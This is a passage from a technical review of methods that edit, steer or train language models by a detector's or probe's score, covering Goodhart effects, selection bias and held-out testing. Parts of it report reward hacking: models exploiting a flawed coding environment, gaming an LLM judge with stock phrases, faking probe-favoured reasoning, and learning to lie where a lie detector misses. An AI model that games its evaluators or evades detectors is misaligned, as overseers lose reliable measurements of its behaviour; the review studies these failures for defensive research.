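Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that it depends on which stage of the model's computation one looks for. When a model answers which sport an athlete plays, some layers look up the sport as the model processes the name, and later components extract it and put it into the required format. A method that ranks components by their effect on the answer tends to find the extraction stage. If an edit breaks only that stage, the model still holds the fact and may retrieve it in another way.

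To locate the lookup stage, they trained a probe after every layer of three models to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In some versions they updated only the lookup layers, and in others only a similar number of weights chosen by their effect on the output.

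The training used one form of question, so Guo and colleagues rephrased it as multiple choice. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over to a useful extent, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other edits did. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits placed by output, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

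Similarly, new probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after the output-based edits. This is the weakest of the three results, because probes were also used to choose the lookup layers.

The advantage did not extend to every task. When the edit relabeled every player of one sport as a golfer, most choices of location worked about equally well. Relearning was a useful test in only one task, because in the others the model relearned the facts too easily or not at all, wherever the edit was made.

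### What later work found

Two later studies planted facts in known weights, so there was no doubt about where the facts were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of certain weights to change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those same weights or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting these facts and keeping others was practically the same in both cases (every p-value was above 0.3), so knowing where the facts were gave no measurable benefit.

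Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, in small random sets of weights, then tried to remove some of the details with three leading unlearning methods. They measured how well the size and direction of each method's changes distinguished the weights holding those details from other weights. A method that changed mainly the right weights would have an AUROC near 1. The best of the three reached 0.515, close to guessing, even though it suppressed the details well under ordinary questioning. A version that was given the locations of the right weights reached 0.915.

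They then retrained the models on other people's details and asked again for the supposedly forgotten ones. The informed version leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numeric details it did no better than the best ordinary method. It also used a different training objective from the other methods, so location may not explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same but did not test whether facts returned after retraining. The location of an edit may therefore have little effect on a model's ordinary answers but still affect how easily the knowledge comes back. That would also fit Guo and colleagues' relearning result. Neither planting experiment can show that ordinary models store facts in such small, separate places.

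### What choosing by mechanism costs

Someone has to find the mechanism first, and a method that finds one mechanism may not work for another. Guo and colleagues could use probes for facts about sports because there were only three possible answers. For a more varied set of facts, they had to trace how components influence one another and analyse the results by hand. Nobody has a comparable account of how a chatbot comes to belittle its customers, and the neurons behind evaluation awareness pose the same difficulty.

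Automatic methods reduce the labour, but their results can vary between runs. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used different random seeds to repeat its search for the relevant parts of a model. The rankings had a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more, where 1 means the same order, and different runs sometimes substituted one part for another with a similar role. Even a ranking that stays the same across runs could be wrong.

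Even the right location may hold other things worth keeping. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied the same three unlearning algorithms and the same data to models that differed in how much structure unwanted and useful knowledge shared. Models with less shared structure lost less useful knowledge for a given amount of forgetting.

Developers who train their own models can avoid the search by deciding in advance which weights will store the unwanted knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines this knowledge to chosen weights so that it can be removed later. After the removal, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover the knowledge, as many as a model whose training data had been filtered to remove it. A model that had unlearned the knowledge after ordinary training needed only 50. The engineers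 with the rude chatbot can't use this method because their model is already trained.

### When a score is good enough

For that chatbot, choosing by score is defensible if the aim is fewer rude replies in ordinary use. The engineers can measure that outcome separately, they can undo a bad ablation, and they don't need to know how the rudeness arises. SGM is a reasonable example to follow. It ranked neurons with a crude statistic, but human annotators confirmed that harmful replies fell, and tests of length and ability showed that the alternative cut replies short.

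The case for choosing by the detector's score is much weaker if the property must stay gone when someone rephrases the request or trains the model further, because a low score does not show that the edit changed the cause. Finding a mechanism may then be worth the extra work, though on present evidence it does not guarantee that the property will stay gone.

The engineers could also combine these methods by ranking all the neurons by prediction, ablating only the best few hundred, and grading the winners with a held-out detector. For comparison, they should change an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same way. In one CausalDetox experiment, steering 36 random heads cut toxicity by 2.1%, compared with 18.3% for heads chosen by probe accuracy and 30.9% for heads chosen by PNS, so the choice of heads mattered. In a similar comparison by Lee and colleagues, three published methods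 for locating facts all did worse than randomly picked weights in both models tested.

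## Correct the score for the number of candidates tried

The winning ablation's 15-point drop in flags probably overstates its real effect, as regressional Goodhart predicts. The engineers can estimate by how much.

Let S be the improvement that the detector shows for a candidate, T the real improvement and E the detector's error, so S = T + E. Suppose T and E vary independently across candidates, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The best estimate of T for a candidate with a known S is then S multiplied by cov(T, S)/var(S). Since E is independent of T, the covariance cov(T, S) is simply var(T), and var(S) is var(T) + var(E). So:

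expected T given S = S × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If T and E vary equally, half of any observed improvement is real on average. (If the average ablation has some effect, the fraction applies to the distance of S from that average.)

Suppose the engineers try 1,000 candidates, and T and E both have a standard deviation of 1. S then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate shows an average improvement of about 4.6, of which only about 2.3 is real.

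| Candidates tried | Standard deviation of the error | Improvement shown by the best | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Under these assumptions, a wider search always increases the real improvement, but slowly, because the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n). Trying a million candidates instead of a thousand adds only 1.1. The noisiest detector produces the highest winning score, 7.2, but the smallest real improvement, 1.4, so someone who compared detectors by their winning scores would choose the worst one.

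### Luck and blind spots

Part of E is luck in which prompts the engineers used and how the chatbot happened to reply. Suppose that none of the 500 ablations changes the true flag rate of 20%, but each one randomly changes which replies the classifier flags. On 50 prompts, an ablation would get ten flags on average, but the luckiest of the 500 would typically get two or three, which would look like a drop from 20% to 5%. On 1,000 prompts, the luckiest would still get about 160 flags, or 16%, so this kind of luck cannot explain most of the engineers' 15 points.

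They can measure how much luck affects the scores by scoring all 500 ablations again on fresh prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the share of the variation that is not luck. If the correlation is 0.9 and the average ablation does nothing, they should expect about 13.5 of the 15 points to remain on fresh prompts.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a search for the best prompt for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes. The chosen prompt raised false alarms on 2 of the 22 clean notes used in the search (9.1%), but on 49 of 224 clean notes not used in the search (21.9%). A prompt with an underlying false-alarm rate of 22% has about a one-in-nine chance of doing that well on 22 notes, so a search over a few dozen prompts could easily find one.

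The rest of E comes from the detector's blind spots, which are the same on fresh prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The model looked for defects in contracts, and a judge model checked whether its reasons matched those of a human reviewer. The system found that certain terms raised the judge's scores, and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. (The suites that used this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases in that range gives both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases.) Fresh contracts would probably not have revealed the problem, because the same terms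 would have raised the judge's scores again.

An error that is the same for every candidate does not affect which one is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simple case of a score that equals the true value plus a constant. The score is wrong, but it ranks the candidates correctly, so the highest-scoring one is still the best.

A bias can be consistent in direction but vary in size from one candidate to another. In one of Wahi's code reviews, the judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program never released memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. If the judge overrated every program by three points, a search would still find the most robust one. But this judge overrated programs that looked tidy, so a search would favour tidy programs.

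### Errors with heavy tails

An error at least five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 600 draws from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

This can make a wider search choose a worse intervention on average, even though its score is far better. Suppose T is still normal, E follows that t distribution, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates then typically shows an improvement of about 7, of which about 0.6 is real on average. The best-scoring of a million typically shows an improvement of about 67, of which only about 0.06 is real on average.

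Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They keep only the candidates with S above a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If E is independent of T and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average T of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, so selecting on S gives no improvement in T. If E has a light enough tail and T has no upper limit, the average T rises without limit. When two normal variables have a very high sum, both are usually high, but if the errors have heavy tails, one extreme error can produce a very high sum by itself.

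Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the scores from two reward models, which score text by how much people would like it. The first model's scores on random text were roughly normal. The second model's scores were roughly normal on text written by a chatbot but ambiguous on random text. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the errors have light tails too, since the researchers could observe only the total score.

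Light tails do not guarantee safety if the size of the error depends on the candidate. In one of their examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose real change is within one standard deviation of the average, and is zero for all others. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average real change among the candidates that pass it ends up at no more than 1.

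The engineers should therefore plot the scores of all 500 ablations. If one score lies far beyond the rest, they should read the chatbot's replies under that ablation before using any formula to shrink the score, because the ablation may have broken the chatbot.

A broken candidate can also score slightly better than the others. In an early version of Wahi's system, the program that rewrote a judge's prompt replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Human experts' ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge used to give, so the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit found the fault.

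### What the best-of-n bound limits

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies to a prompt and a scorer picks the one with the highest score. There is a simple limit on how far this can move the replies from what the model would otherwise have written. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one.

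The formula takes three steps. Let u be the share of the model's possible replies that score below a given one, so for a single random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, u has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. The result is:

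log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be lower, for instance when replies tie. The bound is 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000.

In the same setup, best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was. If the chatbot writes a certain insult once in a million replies, best-of-1,000 sampling cannot produce it more than once in a thousand replies.

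The bound does not limit how wrong the scorer is about the replies it picks. Wahi's framework paper shows that if the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, selection with divergence d can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). This limit is useful for two replies, where it is 0.31M. From 20 replies on, it is more than M, so it adds no information, because the average error can never change by more than M anyway.

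A larger divergence does not necessarily mean larger errors either. In one of Wahi's examples, one set of options diverges from the original model by up to 0.280, and its largest overestimate is 0.33. Another set diverges by only up to 0.013, but its largest overestimate is 0.40. This is because the second set moves towards the one output that the scorer overrates, while the first moves away from it.

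The bound also does not cover the engineers' search, because they are choosing between ablations, not between replies from a fixed chatbot. They could try just two ablations and pick one that turns every reply into gibberish. Wahi makes a similar point in comparing three ways to raise a score: retraining the weights, selecting among outputs and rewriting the prompt. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt does not limit the change in behaviour, since one line can change every reply. The same is true of ablations, so the engineers would have to measure the divergence between the original and edited chatbots directly.

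### When more selection makes things worse

The top-scoring candidate's real improvement keeps rising with the number of candidates when errors are independent and normal, but in experiments with learned scorers it often rises and then falls.

Researchers at OpenAI measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and used those labels to train and check reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by one of these smaller models' scores and graded them with the 6-billion-parameter model.

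As selection became stronger, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the small model. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000.

The paper also derives the shrinkage formula above and notes that the formula cannot explain the fall, because it implies that the true score always rises with the observed one. The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a score on unfamiliar text.

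A toy example in Wahi's framework paper shows that selecting from more than a few candidates can lower true quality. A model has five possible outputs, and the scorer greatly overrates the two rarest. Average true quality is 0.31 without selection and peaks at 0.68 with the highest-scoring of 8 samples. With 1,000 samples it falls to 0.10, because the search almost always finds the rarest output, which is nearly worthless.

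A second scorer in the same example overrates the most common output, and true quality falls from the start. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe how true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise as selection increases. The curve depends on how true quality changes along the scorer's ranking. If it improves all the way to the top, more selection always helps. If only the top few percent are overrated, selection helps until it starts to pick mainly from them.

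Khalaf and colleagues tested the second case on 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The scorer was right except near the top of its ranking, where they made true quality fall as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of replies, picking a reply at random, with higher chances for higher scores, beat best-of-n by 10% with about 50 or more candidates. However, they needed a sample of true scores to set how strongly the method should favor high scores.

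The engineers could similarly have people read replies from the ablations ranked 1st, 10th, 50th and 200th. If the replies from the 10th are more civil than those from the 1st, the engineers have selected too strongly on the detector's score.

Training the scorer on more data allows a wider search, but the useful width grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. That number grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. For their smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to the data fitted badly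 for every scorer. As in the 2022 experiment, a model supplied the true score, and human preferences may behave differently.

### Choose, freeze, then test

The engineers cannot fully check the assumptions about errors that these formulas require. A more direct method is to choose the intervention on one set of data and measure it on another. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) sets out a strict version of this method for steering. Raj tried to steer four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both towards and away from seven behaviours, which makes 56 cases. The behaviours include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination.

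1. Split the examples of each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, 900 examples go to building the steering direction, 300 to choosing the settings and 300 to the final test.
2. Build a direction at every layer from the first set only.
3. Choose the layer on the second set. Raj tried every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then nine neighbouring layers at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
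4. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour that does not cost too much ability. For each of three standard question sets, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy must not fall below a fixed limit, such as −3 percentage points. If no strength both helps and passes, the choice is zero, which means no steering.
5. Freeze the layer and strength.
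6. Test them on the third set of examples and on ability questions that played no part in the choice. The effect survives only if the lower confidence bound for the change in behaviour is above zero and the lower bounds for ability are all within the limit.
7. If it fails, report the failure and do not choose again.

| Permitted loss of ability | Cases with some steering, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Share |
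|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour hardly shrank on the test data. Across the 109 different interventions that the procedure chose, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the data used for choosing and 0.124 on the test data. The search covered more than 100 combinations of layer and strength for each model and behaviour, but many of these combinations were similar, and the real differences between interventions were large compared with the chance variation from the choice of examples. The shrinkage formula predicts little loss under these conditions.

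At the strictest limit, 1 point, 23 of the 24 effects on behaviour held up, but only 9 interventions passed the ability test. The procedure picks the strongest steering that still meets the limit, so it probably favours settings that scored well by chance on the first set of ability questions. Raj adds that some of the ability failures may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss of ability.

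A frozen test corrects for luck but not for a poor measure. Raj's main test used questions with two possible answers. A judge model later graded free-form replies from interventions chosen under the 3-point limit. Steering sycophancy still worked in both directions. For hallucination, steering either way raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, so steering away from hallucination slightly increased it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among the protected abilities, fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

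### What to record

Readers can correct a result for selection only if they know how much selection there was. A study that chooses an intervention by a detector's score should record:

- every candidate it tried and its score, including abandoned ones and repeated random draws;
- the layers and strengths it searched, and the rule for choosing among them;
- the prompts and the version of the detector at each stage;
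- every look at the test data, and what anyone changed afterwards.

The last item is the easiest to leave out. Suppose the engineers take 20 finalists that are all equally rude, test each on its own 1,000 fresh prompts, and report the best score. Luck alone would make that finalist look about 2.4 points better than it is. Because they used this test to choose the finalist, they need to test it again on new prompts to get an unbiased score.

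Wahi's system tries to prevent this by hiding the test cases from the models that propose changes and passing only the overall pass rate to the program that runs the search. Even that rate can leak information if people use it to decide when to stop. The test set must also be large enough. In Wahi's largest suite, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. Most of the other test sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

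## Decide whether the detector's score should train the model

So far, the engineers have used the rudeness classifier to choose among 500 ablations. They could instead fine-tune the chatbot, using the score to adjust its weights slightly at each of hundreds of steps. Each step builds on the last, so training can produce changes that nobody would have listed as candidates. Some researchers hold that developers should never train a model on readings of its own internals, but experiments so far have given mixed results, and much seems to depend on how training uses the score to update the weights.

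### Four routes from the score to the weights

The most direct way to train a model on a detector's score is to pass a gradient through a probe. Suppose the probe's score is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the model's activations, w·h + b is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The engineers add p to the quantity that training minimises. Training then calculates the gradient of p with respect to h, which is p(1 − p)w, and passes it back to the network's weights. To lower the score, this pushes h in the opposite direction to w. If the training text is fixed, such as transcripts of old rude replies, the chatbot can lower the penalty only by changing its activations, not by writing something more civil.

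The engineers could also use the score as a reward. The chatbot writes new replies, the detector scores each one, and training makes the words of the replies with better scores more likely. Training gets only one number per reply, with no information about how to change the activations. If the detector is a probe that reads a frozen copy of the original chatbot as the copy processes the reply, the score depends only on the text, so changing the trained chatbot's activations can't improve the score unless its words change too. If the probe reads the chatbot being trained, the score can also change because the activations have drifted. In both cases, the chatbot can learn to write text that the detector misjudges.

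Another option is to use the detector only before training starts. The chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, and the detector picks the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The detector never scores anything the chatbot writes during training, so the chatbot can't learn by trial and error what the detector misses. It can still pick up any habit that the detector favoured for the wrong reason.

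Finally, the detector may influence only the labels, for instance by sending suspicious replies to a more careful reviewer. A reward model learns from the reviewers' choices to predict which replies they prefer, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. The chatbot can still learn to produce bad replies that the detector misses, if the reward model learns which bad replies got past the reviewers.

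| Route | What training receives | Can the model gain by changing its activations but not its text? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe | Directions for changing the activations | Yes |
| Reward on outputs | One number for each new reply | Not if the probe reads a frozen copy |
| Ranking of pairs | A better and a worse reply, chosen before training | No |
| Labels only | Choices that the detector influenced | No |

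### Toxicity in a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz tried two of these routes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google. They used a version without safety training because the version tuned to follow instructions is hardly ever toxic. They prompted the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not, and they trained each probe on 500 of these examples to predict the label from the average activations at one layer.

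For the ranking route, Wehner and Fritz had the model generate five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. In three experiments, they used the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes to pick the best and worst reply to each prompt, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

For the gradient route, they fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 of the toxic comments and added the probe's score as a penalty. This might let a developer train on unfiltered internet text without making the model more toxic.

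| Training | Replies flagged as toxic | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22–23% | – | – | – |
| Pairs ranked by the classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs ranked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
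| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

All three ways of ranking pairs cut the flagged toxicity by roughly half or a little less, and the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text hardly changed. But each result comes from a single training run tested on 100 prompts, so the percentages are also counts of replies. The differences between 11, 14 and 15 toxic replies are too small to interpret. If the replies before and after training were independent samples with the same true rate of toxicity, a gap as large as the one between 23 and 14 would still occur about one time in ten.

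The same classifier also labelled the probes' training data, ranked the pairs in one experiment and graded every result. If it misses sarcasm, the probes probably learned to miss it too, and sarcastic replies would count as successes in the final test. No second classifier or human reader checked the replies.

More surprisingly, probes separated toxic from harmless replies better, as measured by AUROC, after the model was trained on pairs ranked by probes than after it was trained on pairs ranked by the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features the probes use, because the model must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. However, in every ranking experiment the training step received only pairs of texts, so any effect must come from which replies the probes and the classifier selected. Training on the classifier's pairs may have removed the obvious cases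 and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to sort. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic replies from which to estimate an AUROC.

With the gradient penalty, three fewer replies in 100 were flagged as toxic than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Making the penalty stronger did not reliably help. When the model trained against the average of ten probes, 36% of its replies were toxic at a penalty weight of 1 and 38% at a weight of 1,000. One would expect this if training lowered the penalty mainly by changing activations, since the comments themselves could not change.

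The AUROC of the training probes fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike and left their ranking mostly intact. If so, any fall in the probes' flag rate would come mostly from the general drop in scores.

The two routes also used different training text. One trained the model on its own replies, and the other taught it to imitate toxic comments. The experiment therefore can't show that ranking is generally safer than a gradient penalty. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that it also can't show whether ranking by probe removed whatever produces toxicity inside the model or only kept toxicity out of the text. The second outcome might be good enough for the engineers with the rude chatbot.

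### Probes as a reward for factual accuracy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, for dealing with its own false factual claims, which the study calls hallucinations. They work at Goodfire, which sells tools of this kind and advertises its model-building platform on the page that summarizes the study (Goodfire, *Features as Rewards*).

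A probe is appealing here because it is cheap. A model with web search can check factual claims, but using one as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000 by the study's estimate. Computing the probes' rewards cost about $3,800.

The system uses four probes. While the model answers a question, one probe marks each factual claim and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. If that chance is high, a separate prompt tells the model to decide whether to keep, correct or withdraw the claim, and to write a sentence carrying out that decision. The other two probes estimate whether a correction or a withdrawal succeeded, and their scores serve as the reward. To discourage unnatural text, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the reward by the original model's ratings of how readable and relevant the sentence was.

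Throughout the 360 steps of training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could increase its reward only by writing different sentences.

On 999 test questions, false claims fell by 58%. This figure combines three effects, which are easier to see as numbers of false claims per answer:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Part of the fall |
|---|---|---|
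| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections and withdrawals inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, not counting false claims it put right, but counting true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 58% therefore describes a model that runs together with its probes. On its own, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. The largest part of the fall comes from inserting the corrections into the answer, which seems to make the model more careful in what it writes next. This works to some extent without any training. With the same probes and insertions, the original model's false claims fell by about 31%, against about 57% for the trained model when each wrote one candidate correction at a time. (The headline figure uses the best of 32.)

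Training also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, which the headline figure doesn't show. The original model kept these claims 29–44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, presumably because it had learned that corrections and withdrawals were rewarded. The damage was limited because false alarms were rare, at about 0.9 per answer, but a less accurate detector would have made the model retract many true statements.

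The final grader was not independent of the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled about five million claims for the probes' training data, then graded the test answers with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly believes that a true claim is false, the probes learn the error, and the model gets credit for withdrawing the claim. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, but their description of the audit gives no error rate. Other tests found little sign of side effects. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, and its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge.

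Goodfire also reports that the probes still work after training. The evidence is fairly good for the probes that detect false claims, which caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. But training never used their scores as a reward, so the model was under less pressure to evade them than to evade the reward probes.

The main test of the reward probes had the trained model write 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to pick one. The success rate was the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model, but picking with the probes no longer made much difference. Before training, the model corrected 17% of caught false claims with a single candidate and 31% when the probes picked from 32. After training, the figures were 52% and 55%, and in one of three runs picking did not help at all. The trained model's candidates may have been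 so alike that there was little to choose between. This makes it a weak test of whether the probes still work, though it doesn't show that they failed.

Goodfire's experiment shows that rewarding a model using a frozen copy of it can improve its behaviour, at least as Gemini judges it. Goodfire also concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but the experiment did not really compare the two. The reward was computed from the frozen copy, so changing the trained model's own representations would not by itself raise it.

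### A probe with an AUROC of 0.98

A very accurate probe can still be a bad reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, studies arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer, so no judge model is needed.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using the program's verdicts as the reward. They then built a probe that reads the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and predicts whether its answer will be correct. On 406 new puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. They then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. They did the same with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on the program's verdicts.

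| Starting model | Average probe score, start to end | Accuracy during training, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the program's verdicts | 0.45 to 0.99 | 57% to 32% |
| Earlier version | 0.47 to 0.99 | 30% to 17% |

In the run that began with the better model, accuracy held up for about 30 steps and then collapsed, so a developer who tested this reward in a short trial would have missed the collapse.

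Yeung and Ramaswamy trace the failure to what the probe had learned. Among the answers used to train it, correct ones tended to come with a particular style of reasoning, and the probe responded partly to that style. When the probe became the reward, training produced the style without the correct reasoning. The correlation between a simple measure of the style and correctness was 0.32 before this training and 0.03 after one of the two runs.

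They also report that the probe's direction gained some control over the model's answers. Steering along it made no clear difference to accuracy before training, but after training it gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than steering in a random direction. This result is shaky because it comes from 97 puzzles and one steering strength, and at double that strength the random direction did better.

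It is unclear why this reward failed when Goodfire's worked, because the two studies differed in several ways and no experiment has tested those differences one at a time. The Stanford students replaced the copy that the probe reads with the latest version of the model in each round, while Goodfire never updated its copy. Goodfire's model was also 24 times larger, and its reward included separate ratings of the text. The Stanford study has only two such runs, with one algorithm and one kind of puzzle.

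The probe did no such harm when the students multiplied its score by the program's verdict, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at a tenth of the maximum. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the verdict alone, but the difference could be due to chance. This method requires a program that checks answers reliably, and a developer who has one may not need the probe.

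Probe rewards can also succeed without such a cap. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let the model collect its reward without solving the problem. After ordinary training, the model exploited the flaw in about 79% of test answers. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a probe flagged an answer as cheating, without passing any gradient through the probe. In all three runs with the penalty, the trained model cheated in 0% of test answers. The researchers used the complete set of tests for each problem to determine what counted as cheating, so this result didn't depend on the probe's judgment.

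That probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated detector that was right 90% of the time did worse, leaving an average of 15% cheating. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work as a penalty. The results also depended on how the researchers used the flags. When they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, one of the three runs with the probe learned to cheat.

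### Lie detectors that only influence labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use the detector less directly in training. Cheap reviewers label most replies, but a good lie easily fools them. The lie detector's only role in training is to flag suspicious replies and send them to expensive reviewers, who can recognise a good lie.

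DolusChat, the dataset built to test the scheme, has about 65,000 conversations written by large language models. Each contains some facts given to the assistant, a question about them, a truthful reply, and a deceptive reply that contradicts the facts. The lie detector was a probe trained on 5% of the data.

No people labelled the rest. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers by giving an unflagged lie a value of 2, the truth 1, and a flagged lie −1. If the lie in a pair has value L, the simulated reviewer prefers it to the truth with probability e^L/(e^L + e). That is 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%, as does the follow-up study.)

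Under these values, a lie that the detector misses is still worth more than the truth. If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't tell which ones, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This is more than the truth is worth only if t is below one third. A model trained with a detector that catches more than a third of lies should therefore become honest, unless it learns which lies the detector misses.

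Whether it learned this depended on three things. The most obvious was the detection rate, the share of lies that the detector flags. The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes eight replies to each prompt and learns from how a reward model scores them. The original model lied in about 22% of its replies to these prompts. After training with a detection rate of 95%, it lied in 8%. With a rate of 57%, it lied in 93%, although indiscriminate lying would have earned an average reward of only 0.29, against 1 for telling the truth. Deception rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the detection rate fell below about 75%.

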